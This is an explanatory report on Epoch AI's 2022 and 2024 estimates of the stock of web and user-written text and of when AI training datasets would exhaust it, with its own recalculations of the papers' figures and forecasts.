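# How much low-quality web and user-written text exists, and when AI training would use it up

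## What is "low-quality" text, and what would it mean to run out of it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people mostly wrote for other purposes. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), published in November 2022 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing power and data in AI, estimated how much human text exists in digital form and projected when training datasets would grow as large. It made separate projections for "high-quality" and "low-quality" text. The low-quality stock is by far the larger, and the paper projected that training datasets would match it later, between 2030 and 2050.

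### How a model learns from text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next piece. The training program compares these probabilities with the piece that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that piece more probable. This happens trillions of times. The model's average error is called the loss, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Because the text already contains the next piece, nobody has to label it by hand, so almost any writing can serve as training material, including unedited writing.

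The pieces are called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word breaks into several. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about the flugelhorn player Chuck Mangione, in which "Chuck" is one token, "Mangione" is two and "flugelhorn" is four. For ordinary English, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2024) uses a rule of thumb of 0.8 words per token, while OpenAI recommends 0.75. This difference hardly matters for estimates that are uncertain by a factor of ten. Comparing Epoch's own estimates does require a conversion, because its researchers counted words in 2022 and tokens in 2024. At 0.8 words per token, a trillion words is about 1.25 trillion tokens.

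Dataset size is the number of words or tokens in the text a developer trains a model on, counted once even if the model trains on the same text several times. The stock is all the text of a given kind that has accumulated by a given date, as opposed to what people add in a year.

### Why data began to look scarce

Until 2022, developers spent most of their extra computing power on larger models and trained them on roughly the same amount of text. Their reason was a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a formula fitted to experiments that relates a model's loss to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. According to that law, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger.

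Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this advice. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit the results with the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because human writing is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Training costs about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with less text.

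The best split is the one where moving a little of the budget between model size and data no longer helps, which happens when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. In the experiments, the two exponents were nearly equal. When they are equal, the ratio $D/N$ is the same at every budget, as the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also shows, and the best dataset size grows with the square root of computing power. The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting $D = 20N$ into the formula for computing power gives $D \approx \sqrt{3.3\,C}$. Researchers call training at this ratio compute-optimal.

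Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction. They trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60. The table compares the two with other models of the time and with the sizes Hoffmann and colleagues projected for the future.

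| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Projected | 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 21 |
| Projected | 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion | 22 |

Even if the need for text grows only with the square root of computing power, it grows quickly, because computing power for AI grows very fast. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2 had five years earlier. Another increase of that size would require about ten times as much text under the 2020 law and a hundred times as much under the 2022 one.

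The projections in the last two rows reach far beyond the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable training runs at large scale, and no model in any of their runs went through its data more than once. Twenty tokens per parameter is nonetheless still used as a reference point, including in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Many developers now deliberately go well above it, because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run. This practice, called overtraining, further increases the demand for text.

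The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in a 2022 post titled "chinchilla's wild implications" that, as a consequence, training data would soon become the bottleneck for larger language models. Epoch's researchers started from this argument and tried to improve on it with measurements. They already kept records of the datasets behind past models, from which they could calculate how fast datasets were growing. They also had forecasts of computing power, which can be converted into forecasts of dataset size using the Chinchilla law. They still needed to know how much text exists in the world.

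### The two kinds of text

In the 2022 paper, high-quality text is text that has passed some filter for usefulness. Publishers turn down most manuscripts, referees vet scientific papers, and Wikipedia's volunteers keep correcting articles for years. For an ordinary web page, the filter may be only the approval of other users. Developers were already using all these kinds of text, which is what unites the category. Epoch AI later described it as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and papers.

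"Low-quality" text is the researchers' name for the total stock of text, unfiltered. They estimated the high-quality part of it separately. Ordinary users wrote most of the total, and a text can be good and still be counted in it. The total includes a tweet about a late train and a phone message asking who is buying milk, as well as a forum reply that explains how to bleed a radiator and a blog post that a retired botanist spent a month writing.

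Some text is hard to classify as low- or high-quality. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 recalls how programmers would search for an error message and find a five-year-old answer on the site Stack Overflow, with votes and objections from seventy or eighty people attached (*AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), roughly "AI is eating up the internet, and we have almost nothing left to feed it"). Such an answer is a forum reply, but it has been through a harsher review than many books. Xu's *We could run out of data to train AI language programs* reports that Pablo Villalobos, the lead author of the 2022 paper, conceded that the line between the two kinds can be fuzzy.

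When a shortage would begin depends on how useful unfiltered text is for training. If a model gains almost as much from an average forum thread as from an encyclopedia, the date when low-quality text runs out matters most. If it gains little, the shortage starts when high-quality text runs out, however much low-quality text remains. Hoffmann and colleagues leaned toward the second view in 2022, when they "speculatively" expected larger datasets to help only if the data was high-quality. Epoch's researchers moved toward the first view. Their director, Jaime Sevilla, said in an April 2024 interview with Quach (2024), *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that they had become less sure about training only on high-quality text, and that broader kinds of data might be enough to keep scaling going, though "perhaps not to the same degree".

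### Which text runs out in 2026?

The 2022 projection had high-quality text running out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Only the first date became famous, and articles repeating it changed its meaning slightly. Villalobos and colleagues meant 2026 as an outer limit, with central estimates in 2024. Xu's article has "as early as 2026" and The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* has "as soon as 2026", which both make it the earliest date. Both articles correctly apply the date to high-quality text. Readers who remember only that "AI runs out of data in 2026" miss that distinction, and they overlook the low-quality stock, which is several times larger and which the same researchers expected to last at least four years longer.

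Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, revised the whole analysis and projected that datasets would match the stock of usable public text between 2026 and 2032. The year 2026 was therefore in both the old forecast and the new one. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written*, explained that the earlier 2026 was a cutoff for high-quality text, while the later one is the near end of a range for public text in general. Others have mixed up the two forecasts. In August 2026, for example, 爱范儿 printed the 2024 range and then added that high-quality text might run out as early as 2026, although Epoch's researchers had replaced that older forecast two years before.

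Such mistakes are easy to make because the preprint server arXiv stores the 2024 revision as the second version of the 2022 paper, under the same number. A reader who follows an old citation for "low-quality language data, 2030 to 2050" now lands by default on the revision, which gives no separate date for this broad stock. Naming the version in a citation avoids this confusion. For the revision, it is clearer still to cite the text in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

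### What "exhausted" means

In these projections, a stock is exhausted in the year when the largest training dataset is as big as the stock. Jones (2024), in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, described this as two trend lines converging, around 2028 in the revised estimate.

The text does not disappear in that year. Ten companies can train on the same forum thread, and each can use it again for its next model. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, compared the situation to a "literal gold rush" in an interview with O'Brien, but the comparison is misleading in one respect, because a miner who takes gold leaves less for the next one. People also go on writing, so the stock of text keeps growing after its exhaustion date, though more slowly than the datasets do. At that point, a developer can no longer make the next dataset several times larger using the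 same kind of material.

The projected date also doesn't require anyone to have collected all the text. The broad 2022 stock includes private messages, which Epoch AI thinks developers are unlikely to use at scale because there are legal obstacles and rival companies hold the messages on separate platforms. A developer without access to them would run short of text before the date projected for the full stock.

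A developer with a fixed dataset can still make progress by enlarging the model, but only up to a limit. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the term $B/D^{\beta}$ is constant when $D$ is fixed, so a larger model can bring the loss closer to $E + B/D^{\beta}$ but never below it. For a dataset of 300 trillion tokens, Epoch AI calculated that larger models alone could bring gains equivalent to scaling up compute-optimal training by up to another hundredfold, after which progress would plateau.

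Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2022 that all their conclusions, including their projected dates, depended on the "unrealistic assumptions" that trends in data use and production would continue and that nobody would find a major way to learn more from less text. They thought such a discovery rather likely. Unlabeled data had never been scarce, so researchers had had little reason to use it efficiently, and easy efficiency gains probably remained. They also pointed to synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training.

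They accordingly gave only about a 20 percent chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of computing power used in training by 2040, even though they calculated that low-quality text would probably run out by mid-century. The 20 percent figure comes from a poll of some members of Epoch's team, whose answers they combined with a geometric mean. That method pulls the result toward the lower answers, so estimates of 10 and 40 percent would yield 20, where an ordinary average would yield 25. A poll of a few colleagues is weak evidence, and "significantly" is open to interpretation.

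## How was the amount of text estimated?

Nobody can count the world's digital text directly, because most of it is stored on the servers of companies that do not publish totals. In both their 2022 and 2024 papers, Epoch AI's researchers instead estimated it by multiplying the number of internet users in each year by the amount an average user writes, then adding up the years.

### Counting writers

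For a single year, the method is a product of three factors:

$$\text{words per year} = \text{population} \times \text{internet penetration} \times \text{words per user}$$

Internet penetration is the share of the world's population that uses the internet. It has followed an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then gradually levelling off. The United Nations publishes past and projected population. The researchers had no measurement of the third factor, the number of words an average user writes. In 2022 they assumed that it is between 10,000 and 100,000 words a year and never changes. For comparison, they noted that someone who sends five ten-word text messages a day writes almost 20,000 words a year, and that a professional writer can finish a 100,000-word book in six months.

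The appendix to Epoch AI's 2024 paper gives the sum over the years as an integral:

$$S(y) = D_{y_0} \int_{1950}^{y} \frac{H(x)\,\sigma\big(0.15\,(x-2016)\big)}{H(y_0)\,\sigma\big(0.15\,(y_0-2016)\big)}\,dx, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$S(y)$ is the stock in year $y$, and $H(x)$ is the world's population in year $x$. The S-curve $\sigma$ reaches 50 percent in 2016, and 0.15 sets how steeply it rises. The numerator is therefore the number of internet users in year $x$, and the denominator is the number in a reference year $y_0$. $D_{y_0}$ is the amount of text people produced in that year. For an earlier year with half as many internet users as the reference year, the formula adds half as much text.

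A recalculation for 2022 with rounded population figures shows how this works. The S-curve stands at $\sigma(0.9)$, or 71 percent, and 71 percent of 8 billion people is 5.7 billion users. Adding up the users of every year since 1950 gives about 60 billion person-years of internet use, three quarters of them after 2010. At 10,000 words per person-year the stock is 600 trillion words, and at 100,000 it is 6,000 trillion. The researchers' range is so wide that the sensible midpoint is the geometric one, about 32,000 words, which gives

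$$6 \times 10^{10} \times 3.2 \times 10^{4} \approx 2 \times 10^{15} \text{ words,}$$

or 2,000 trillion. This matches the median in the 2022 paper.

The stock's growth rate follows from the same figures. In 2022, 5.7 billion users each added one year of writing to the existing 60 billion person-years, an increase of a little over 9 percent. The researchers put the growth at about 8 percent, a rate the formula reaches around 2026. The rate then keeps falling, to below 7 percent by 2030 and about 4.5 percent by 2040, because the stock gets bigger every year while the number of new users shrinks.

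### Five estimates for 2022

In 2022, the researchers ran this calculation alongside four others. The table gives all five in trillions of words.

| Model | Main inputs | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | 5,000 to 20,000 words spoken or written per person per day, of which devices record 0.5 to 50 percent | 146,000 | 34,000 to 428,000 |
| Internet users | 10,000 to 100,000 words per user per year | 2,000 | 650 to 6,300 |
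| Popular platforms | Words on Twitter, YouTube and blogs, divided by their assumed 5 to 40 percent share of the internet | 440 | 120 to 1,500 |
| Indexed websites | Tens of billions of pages of 500 to 50,000 words | 220 | 10 to 1,000 (from the inputs) |
| Common Crawl | 8 to 44 trillion new words a year in a public archive of web pages | 96 | 45 to 280 |
| All five combined | | 740 | 69 to 71,000 |

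The caption of the paper's own table calls this "high-quality" data, which is a mistake. These are the estimates of the low-quality stock.

The combined estimate is $7.4 \times 10^{14}$ words, with a range from $6.9 \times 10^{13}$ to $7.1 \times 10^{16}$, a factor of about a thousand. Much of this uncertainty arises because the models count different things. Common Crawl is a sample of the pages that search engines list, those pages are part of what internet users write, and that writing is part of everything people say or type within reach of a device. Most of the models therefore estimate nested sets of text, and 740 trillion words is not really the size of any of them.

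The researchers interpreted the range by who could gather the text: roughly $10^{14}$ words for one large company, $10^{15}$ for all large technology companies together, and $10^{16}$ for humanity. On this reading, the amount of text available depends on who is collecting it and what they are allowed to record. All the medians except the one for recorded speech are well below $10^{16}$, so a collection of that size would probably need to include calls and meetings as well as writing.

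Recorded speech is also the weakest of the five estimates. The range for the share of words that devices record, 0.5 to 50 percent, is so wide that the share is almost unknown. If a person speaks 10,000 words a day and devices record 5 percent of them, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, that leaves about 180,000 recorded words a year. This is near the bottom of the range the researchers used, 160,000 to 2.6 million. A lower figure for speech would reduce the top of the combined range but not change the other four estimates.

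Only two of the models, internet users and popular platforms, are meant to measure the same quantity, which is everything people put on the internet. Their medians differ by a factor of four to five, although their ranges overlap. The platform model starts from three sources with public statistics, and tweets make up most of its total. The appendix miscalculates Twitter's output as 2 to 20 trillion words a year. At 500 million tweets a day and 10 to 50 words per tweet, the correct range is 1.8 to 9.1 trillion. Correcting this lowers the middle estimate for the three sources combined by at most about 30 percent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

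The assumed length of a tweet matters more. Educating Silicon's blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), which independently estimates the amount of text in the world, uses Twitter's own 2018 average of 33 characters, or about six words. It excludes the quarter of tweets thought to come from bots and estimates a total of 0.8 trillion words a year, less than half the corrected minimum.

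The researchers thought the three sources hold 5 to 40 percent of the internet's text, so they then divided the total by that share. They gave no source for the share, and the answer is eight times larger at 5 percent than at 40 percent.

### Testing the assumptions

The S-curve is the easiest part of the method to check. Our World in Data puts the share of the world's population online at half a percent in 1990 and under 7 percent around 2000, and its *6 in 10 people in the world regularly use the Internet* gives 30 percent for 2010 and 60 percent for 2020. The most recent count is from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. In November, ITU (2026) estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent, use the internet in 2026, and revised its 2025 figure to 74 percent.

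| Year | S-curve of the 2024 paper | Estimated share online |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2000 | 8% | under 7% |
| 2010 | 29% | 30% |
| 2020 | 65% | 60% |
| 2025 | 79% | 74% |
| 2026 | 82% | 76% |

The curve has been about five percentage points too high in recent years. In 2022 the researchers had put its midpoint, 50 percent, in 2018. With that date, the same formula gives 74 percent for 2025 and 77 percent for 2026, almost exactly the ITU's figures, though it fits 2010 worse. Moving the midpoint two years later lowers the person-years up to 2022 from 60 billion to about 50 billion and the stock of text by a sixth. The choice of curve hardly matters, because the assumed output per user spans a factor of ten.

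Constant output per user is a much bigger assumption. Our World in Data uses the ITU's definition of a user, which is anyone who has been online from any location in the last three months. That includes both an office worker who types all day and a farmer who borrows a phone once a month. Most people who are still offline live in poorer countries. ITU finds that 93 percent of people are online in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones, where the average mobile subscription uses about a sixth as much data as in high-income countries. Traffic is mostly video, so it is a poor measure of writing, but the next billion users will probably write less than the first billion did. But people who have been online for years may write more than they used to, because they now always have a phone at hand.

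To support the assumption, Epoch AI's 2024 paper cites the roughly constant number of tweets per user on Twitter and similar observations for other platforms such as Wikipedia. This is weaker support than it seems, because a person could tweet at a steady rate for ten years while also joining three group chats, and the tweet count would not include those messages. However, a large error about how much people wrote in the 1990s would barely change the total, because three quarters of the person-years up to 2022 fall after 2010.

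The researchers also tested the shape of their curve on Reddit, a discussion site whose full history is public. They fitted three functions to the number of posts per month: an exponential, an S-curve, and the product of the two. All three look reasonable on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale the product fits recent years much better. This is because Reddit's growth slowed without stopping, whereas an exponential cannot slow down and an S-curve has to stop growing.

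So the test supports the idea that text production keeps growing at a falling rate. It does not test the amount of text, because it counts posts, not words, and covers only one site, whose growth depends on its own popularity as well as on how many people are online. The product also has more adjustable numbers than either function alone, so it would be expected to fit better. The researchers note that the Reddit data cover too short a period for the slowdown in population growth to show, so the test cannot check that part of the model either.

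### The 2024 recount

For the 2024 paper, the researchers replaced the guess about words per user with statistics from large platforms. They estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024, the reference year, and used this estimate for $D_{y_0}$ in the integral. By the formula, all internet use up to then amounts to about eleven and a half years at the 2024 rate. Multiplying that by 300 trillion, the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, gives roughly 3,450 trillion tokens. The paper's result is a little lower, at 3,100 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. It covers the indexed web, which is the pages that search engines list, and the deep web, which is the text that search engines cannot reach, most of it on closed platforms.

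At 0.8 words per token, 3,100 trillion tokens is about 2,500 trillion words. This is more than three times the combined estimate of 2022, but close to the 2,400 trillion words that the 2022 internet-user model gives when carried forward two years. The new figures are also consistent with the 2022 guess about output per user. ITU (2025) counted 5.8 billion users in 2024, so 300 trillion tokens is about 41,000 words per user a year, or 110 a day. The new figures put the share of text from Twitter, YouTube and blogs at perhaps 1 or 2 percent, below the 5 to 40 percent used in the 2022 platform model.

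An appendix to the 2024 paper gives the platform statistics, but none of its calculations produces the range of 180 to 500 trillion tokens. For each of four platforms, the researchers multiplied the number of users, posts per user and tokens per post, then multiplied the result by the number of years the platform had been about its present size. They then estimated the size of the whole web by dividing each platform's tokens by its share of web traffic. Facebook, for example, holds about 100 trillion tokens and receives 3.6 percent of traffic, which implies about 3,000 trillion tokens for the whole web. The geometric mean of the four estimates is 760 trillion, which the researchers used as the size of the deep web and expected to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

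The third column of the following table is this report's own calculation, which repeats the multiplications with the inputs printed in the appendix. All stocks are in trillions of tokens.

| Platform | Stock in the paper | Stock recalculated | Traffic share | Whole web, in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 68 | 3.6% | 3,000 |
| Instagram | 8 | 3 to 6 | 1.5% | 580 |
| Twitter | 17 | 12 | 1.3% | 1,370 |
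| Reddit | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.44% | 140 |

The differences for Facebook and Twitter look like generous rounding. For Instagram, the appendix converts 66,000 posts a minute to "about 100 million per year" when it is about 100 million a day, although the token count that follows is much closer to the daily figure. Reddit's 60,000 posts and 500,000 comments a day, at the lengths given, would produce 5 billion tokens a year, but the appendix gives 75 billion. The daily counts may each be missing a zero, which would bring the result to 49 billion. Correcting the first three platforms lowers the mean from 760 trillion to about 500 trillion, and correcting Reddit too lowers it to about 250 trillion. Both are still within the order of magnitude the researchers allowed.

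Estimating text from traffic is a larger problem. Estimates based on the four platforms differ by a factor of twenty, which suggests that a site's share of visits is a poor guide to how much people write there. Language complicates the estimate further. Educating Silicon estimates that Weibo, a Chinese platform with about as many daily users as Twitter, holds three and a half times as much text, because its posts are longer and each Chinese character conveys more meaning.

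Two estimates can agree partly by luck, as they do for Facebook. Educating Silicon arrives at 140 trillion tokens, close to Epoch's 100 trillion, from 6 trillion posts of 17.5 words each. Epoch's inputs imply fewer than 400 billion posts in ten years, each more than twice as long, with comments making up most of the text.

Private messages add about as much text as the platforms. Meta's apps were handling 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and messages in a sample of 6 million from WhatsApp averaged 5.66 words. Epoch AI's researchers converted this average to 4.5 tokens, which gives 165 trillion tokens a year and an accumulated total of "over a quadrillion" (1,000 trillion). But they multiplied by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing. The correct figure is about 7 tokens per message, or 260 trillion tokens a year. The error makes their yearly estimate more than a third too low, but the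 accumulated total is stated loosely enough that it still holds.

The integral adds up everything people have written, including messages they later deleted. Educating Silicon counts only the messages that companies still have, which is the relevant amount for a developer looking for training data. It assumes that companies store three quarters of messages and hold about three years' worth, and gets 650 trillion tokens.

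The researchers made a significant accounting error with email. They assumed that a tenth of the more than 300 billion emails people receive each day are unique and that these average 50 words, which yields 625 trillion tokens. They described this as similar in size to the deep web, but it counts only one year of email, while the deep-web figure covers text that built up over a decade or more. Ten years of email at that rate would come to over 6,000 trillion tokens, twice the estimate for the entire web. A single year also exceeds the 500 trillion tokens at the top of the range for everything people uploaded in 2024, so the 3,100 trillion cannot include email on these assumptions.

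The assumed tenth may well be too high. Educating Silicon excludes spam and copies to multiple recipients and estimates 11 billion unique emails a day, about a third of the number that assumption implies, and 1,200 trillion tokens in storage. Even 1,200 trillion tokens would add more than a third to Epoch's 3,100 trillion. The addition would not affect the 2024 paper's main forecast, which is based on public text and a separate count of web pages.

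## How does a stock become a date, and why did the date move earlier?

To estimate when AI training would use up a stock of text, Epoch AI's researchers needed a second curve, showing the size of the largest training dataset over time. In 2022 they projected it in two ways.

### Two projections of demand

The simpler projection extends the past trend. In *Trends in training dataset sizes*, Villalobos and Ho (2022) collected more than 200 notable machine-learning models, 79 of them language models, and recorded how many distinct words each language model trained on. Since 1990, language datasets had grown about 1.7-fold a year and ten-million-fold in total. The largest dataset, FLAN, had 1.87 trillion words. The projection therefore starts from 2 trillion words in 2022 and doubles every 15.8 months.

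Villalobos and colleagues warned that this trend alone was likely to mislead, because an abnormally large increase in computing power had supported it over the previous decade. Their other projection starts from a forecast of computing power, Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*. Since about 2010, the computing power used for the largest models had doubled every six months, compared with roughly every twenty months before. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, so the forecast gradually returns to the slower pace. It gives 75 percent weight to a scenario in which the fast pace can last about 8 more years, 20 percent to 12 years and 5 percent to 18.

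Under the Chinchilla law, dataset size grows with the square root of computing power, so it takes twice as long to double as computing power does. It doubles in one year at the fast pace and in more than three years at the slow one. The compute projection grows faster than the historical trend at first and more slowly later. The table gives the median exhaustion year for each combination, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

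| Stock | Trend projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 [2028.4; 2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6; 2048.9] |
| High-quality text | 2024.5 [2023.5; 2025.7] | 2024.1 [2023.2; 2025.3] |

For high-quality text, the two methods give nearly the same dates, because datasets were already close to the size of the stock and the curves had little time to diverge. For low-quality text, the medians are eight years apart. The 2022 paper's headline figure of "2030 to 2050" roughly covers both methods' ranges, which together run from 2028 to 2049. Its conclusion gives "2030 to 2040", which is closer to the span between the two medians.

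### Working out the crossing by hand

If the stock and the datasets each grow at a steady rate, the number of years until they meet is

$$T = \frac{\log_{10}(S/D)}{\log_{10} g_D - \log_{10} g_S}$$

where $S$ is the stock today, $D$ is the largest dataset today, and $g_S$ and $g_D$ are the factors by which they grow each year. The 2022 median for the stock, 740 trillion words, is 370 times the starting dataset of 2 trillion. Doubling every 15.8 months means growing by a factor of 1.69 a year. For the stock, 7 percent a year is a fair average up to the mid-2030s. This gives

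$$T \approx \frac{2.57}{0.229 - 0.029} \approx 13 \text{ years,}$$

which, counted from late 2022, is about 2036. The published median of 2032.4 is more than three years earlier. To get that date from these growth rates, the stock would have to be about 170 trillion words, less than a quarter of the published estimate. Faster dataset growth does not quite close the gap either. Villalobos and Ho put the upper end of their 95 percent interval at a factor of 1.9 a year, and even at that pace the central stock lasts until 2033.

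The trend line reaches the low estimate of the stock, 69 trillion words, around 2031 and the high estimate, 71,000 trillion words, around 2045. Both dates are later than the corresponding ends of the published range, 2028.4 and 2039.2.

The difference is reversed for the compute projection. The next table gives all amounts in trillions of tokens. It applies the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule to Epoch AI's median projection of computing power and increases the stock by 7 percent a year.

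| Year | Dataset, trend projection | Dataset, compute projection | Low-quality stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 | 16 | 1,100 |
| 2030 | 110 | 390 | 1,500 |
| 2040 | 21,000 | 29,000 | 3,000 |

On these figures, the compute projection reaches the stock around 2034, more than six years before the published median of 2040.5. Some delay is expected because the uncertainties are lopsided. Computing power in 2030 could fall much further below its median than it could rise above it, and the stock could be a hundred times larger than its median but only about ten times smaller. Both make the median crossing date later than the date when the two medians cross. But the lopsided uncertainty in the stock should also delay the trend date, so the trend date of 2032.4 is harder to explain.

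The central inputs therefore give a date in the mid-2030s under each projection, and the eight-year gap between the published medians probably exaggerates how much the choice of projection matters.

The formula also shows why such a rough estimate of the stock can give a usable date. Multiplying the stock by ten adds 1 to the numerator, which at the 2022 growth rates moves the date back by $1/0.20 = 5$ years. By 2024 the researchers estimated that datasets were growing 2.4 times a year. At that rate, ten times as much text adds less than three years. The thousandfold range of the 2022 stock estimate becomes a range of about fifteen years at the older rate and less than nine at the newer one. An error in the growth rate of datasets is more serious, since it changes the denominator and affects every year of the forecast.

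### The 2024 forecast

The researchers based the revised forecast on the indexed web, whose size they estimated from word frequencies. They picked 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each occurs in RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages.

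That was the median of the 100 estimates, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. Common Crawl has 75 billion distinct addresses. The researchers estimate that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens of text, or about 2,000 per page, with an interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens.

Google's result counts are an unreliable basis for estimating the web's size. Google's interface for programmers, which the researchers used, reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words, so the estimate could be too high. It could also be too low because of the language mix. About 45 percent of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one observatory of online languages puts the English share of the web at only 20 percent, and using that figure would multiply the estimate by up to 2.25. Either correction would move the exhaustion date by about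 a year at most.

The researchers then made two adjustments to get from the raw text to the effective stock. They assumed that 10 to 40 percent of it is good enough to keep after filtering. They also allowed for repeated passes over the same text, which the 2022 projections had not done. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in experiments first published in 2023, carried out 400 training runs and found that up to four passes over the same data gave almost the same loss as an equal amount of new text. With more repetition, the benefit of further training eventually fell to zero. Epoch AI took repetition to be worth a factor of two to five. Using the geometric midpoints of both ranges,

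$$510 \times 0.2 \times 3.2 \approx 330 \text{ trillion tokens,}$$

close to the published effective stock of 300 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion of these are distinct tokens. Training on them several times makes them worth as much as 300 trillion tokens of new text.

On the demand side, the researchers again used a historical trend and a compute projection, but this time combined them into one forecast. The largest datasets were at about 10 trillion tokens and growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The effective stock is 30 times larger, and with 7 percent growth in the stock the formula gives

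$$T \approx \frac{1.48}{0.380 - 0.029} \approx 4.2 \text{ years,}$$

or early 2028 if the count starts in January 2024. This time the published median, 2028, agrees with the hand calculation. The growth of the stock barely matters here. The researchers noted that Google's index had shown no steady growth over the previous decade, perhaps because dead links cancel out new pages or because Google limits its size. Setting the growth to zero brings the date forward by only about four months.

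The published 80 percent range for the date is 2026 to 2032. The 2022 ranges are 90 percent, so the new forecast looks a little more certain by comparison than it is. The growth rate of demand was also unsettled. In April 2024, two months before the revision, Sevilla told Quach that the data used for training was growing by 200 percent a year, while data on the internet was growing by about 7 percent. Taken literally, 200 percent growth means tripling every year, which would bring the crossing forward to 2027.

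### What overtraining does to the date

The compute part of the forecast assumes compute-optimal training, but many developers overtrain their models. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, which is about ten times the compute-optimal ratio.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. With a fixed compute budget, using five times as many tokens per parameter therefore means shrinking the model by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, and enlarging the dataset by the same factor. At the 2024 growth rate, this brings exhaustion of the text forward by about a year. Overtraining by a factor of 100 requires ten times as much text and brings exhaustion forward by almost three years. Epoch AI's own projections are 2027 for the fivefold case and 2025 for the hundredfold case.

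The researchers chose these factors with a simple model of a developer's profits. The developer sells $I$ tokens of output at price $P$ and chooses the model size, the dataset size and the price that maximize

$$I(P - 2N) - 6ND, \qquad I = I_0\,L^{-r}P^{-h}$$

within a fixed budget of computing power for training and use together. Producing one token costs about $2N$ operations. $L$ is the part of the loss that more parameters or data can reduce, and $I_0$ sets the overall level of demand. The exponent $r$ measures how strongly customers respond to a better model, and $h$ how strongly they respond to price.

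With $r = 7$ and $h = 1.1$, the most profitable choice is close to compute-optimal. Raising $h$ to 2 leads to fivefold overtraining. With $r = 10$ and $h = 2.4$, overtraining increases with the training budget and reaches about a hundredfold at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The researchers tried out these values rather than estimating them from sales, so the 2025 date shows how far overtraining could go in a market where customers care a great deal about both price and quality, but is little evidence of how likely such a market is.

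### What became of the low-quality stock

In the 2024 paper, a single effective stock replaced the two quality classes used in 2022. Epoch AI's comparison of the two papers covers only the high-quality date, which moved later, from 2024 to 2028. In 2022 the researchers had estimated high-quality text, about half of it curated, at roughly 10 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues then showed in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages can do better than curated collections. This finding made the usable stock about five times larger, and repeated passes multiplied it by another two to five. Together these raise 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, a little below the new estimate.

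The broad stock no longer has a projected date for when it would be used up. The paper treats text on closed platforms, such as private messages, as a reserve that developers probably will not use, partly because of legal obstacles and divided ownership. The researchers also called such use a "grave violation" of the privacy of people who had never expected anyone to train AI on their text. They thought social media posts were probably of much lower quality than web pages, but acknowledged that the quality of instant messages is not well documented.

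The privacy and ownership arguments are stronger than the quality argument. A company that owns a large platform may still be able to train on its own users' posts, but that gives it only part of the reserve and doesn't help its competitors.

Even the whole reserve would not delay exhaustion by much. The researchers put platforms and messages at about 1,000 trillion tokens each. Adding both to an upper estimate of the indexed web, also about 1,000 trillion, would triple the stock, which they calculated would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. Adding both to their central estimate of 510 trillion instead would increase the stock almost fivefold and delay exhaustion by about two years.

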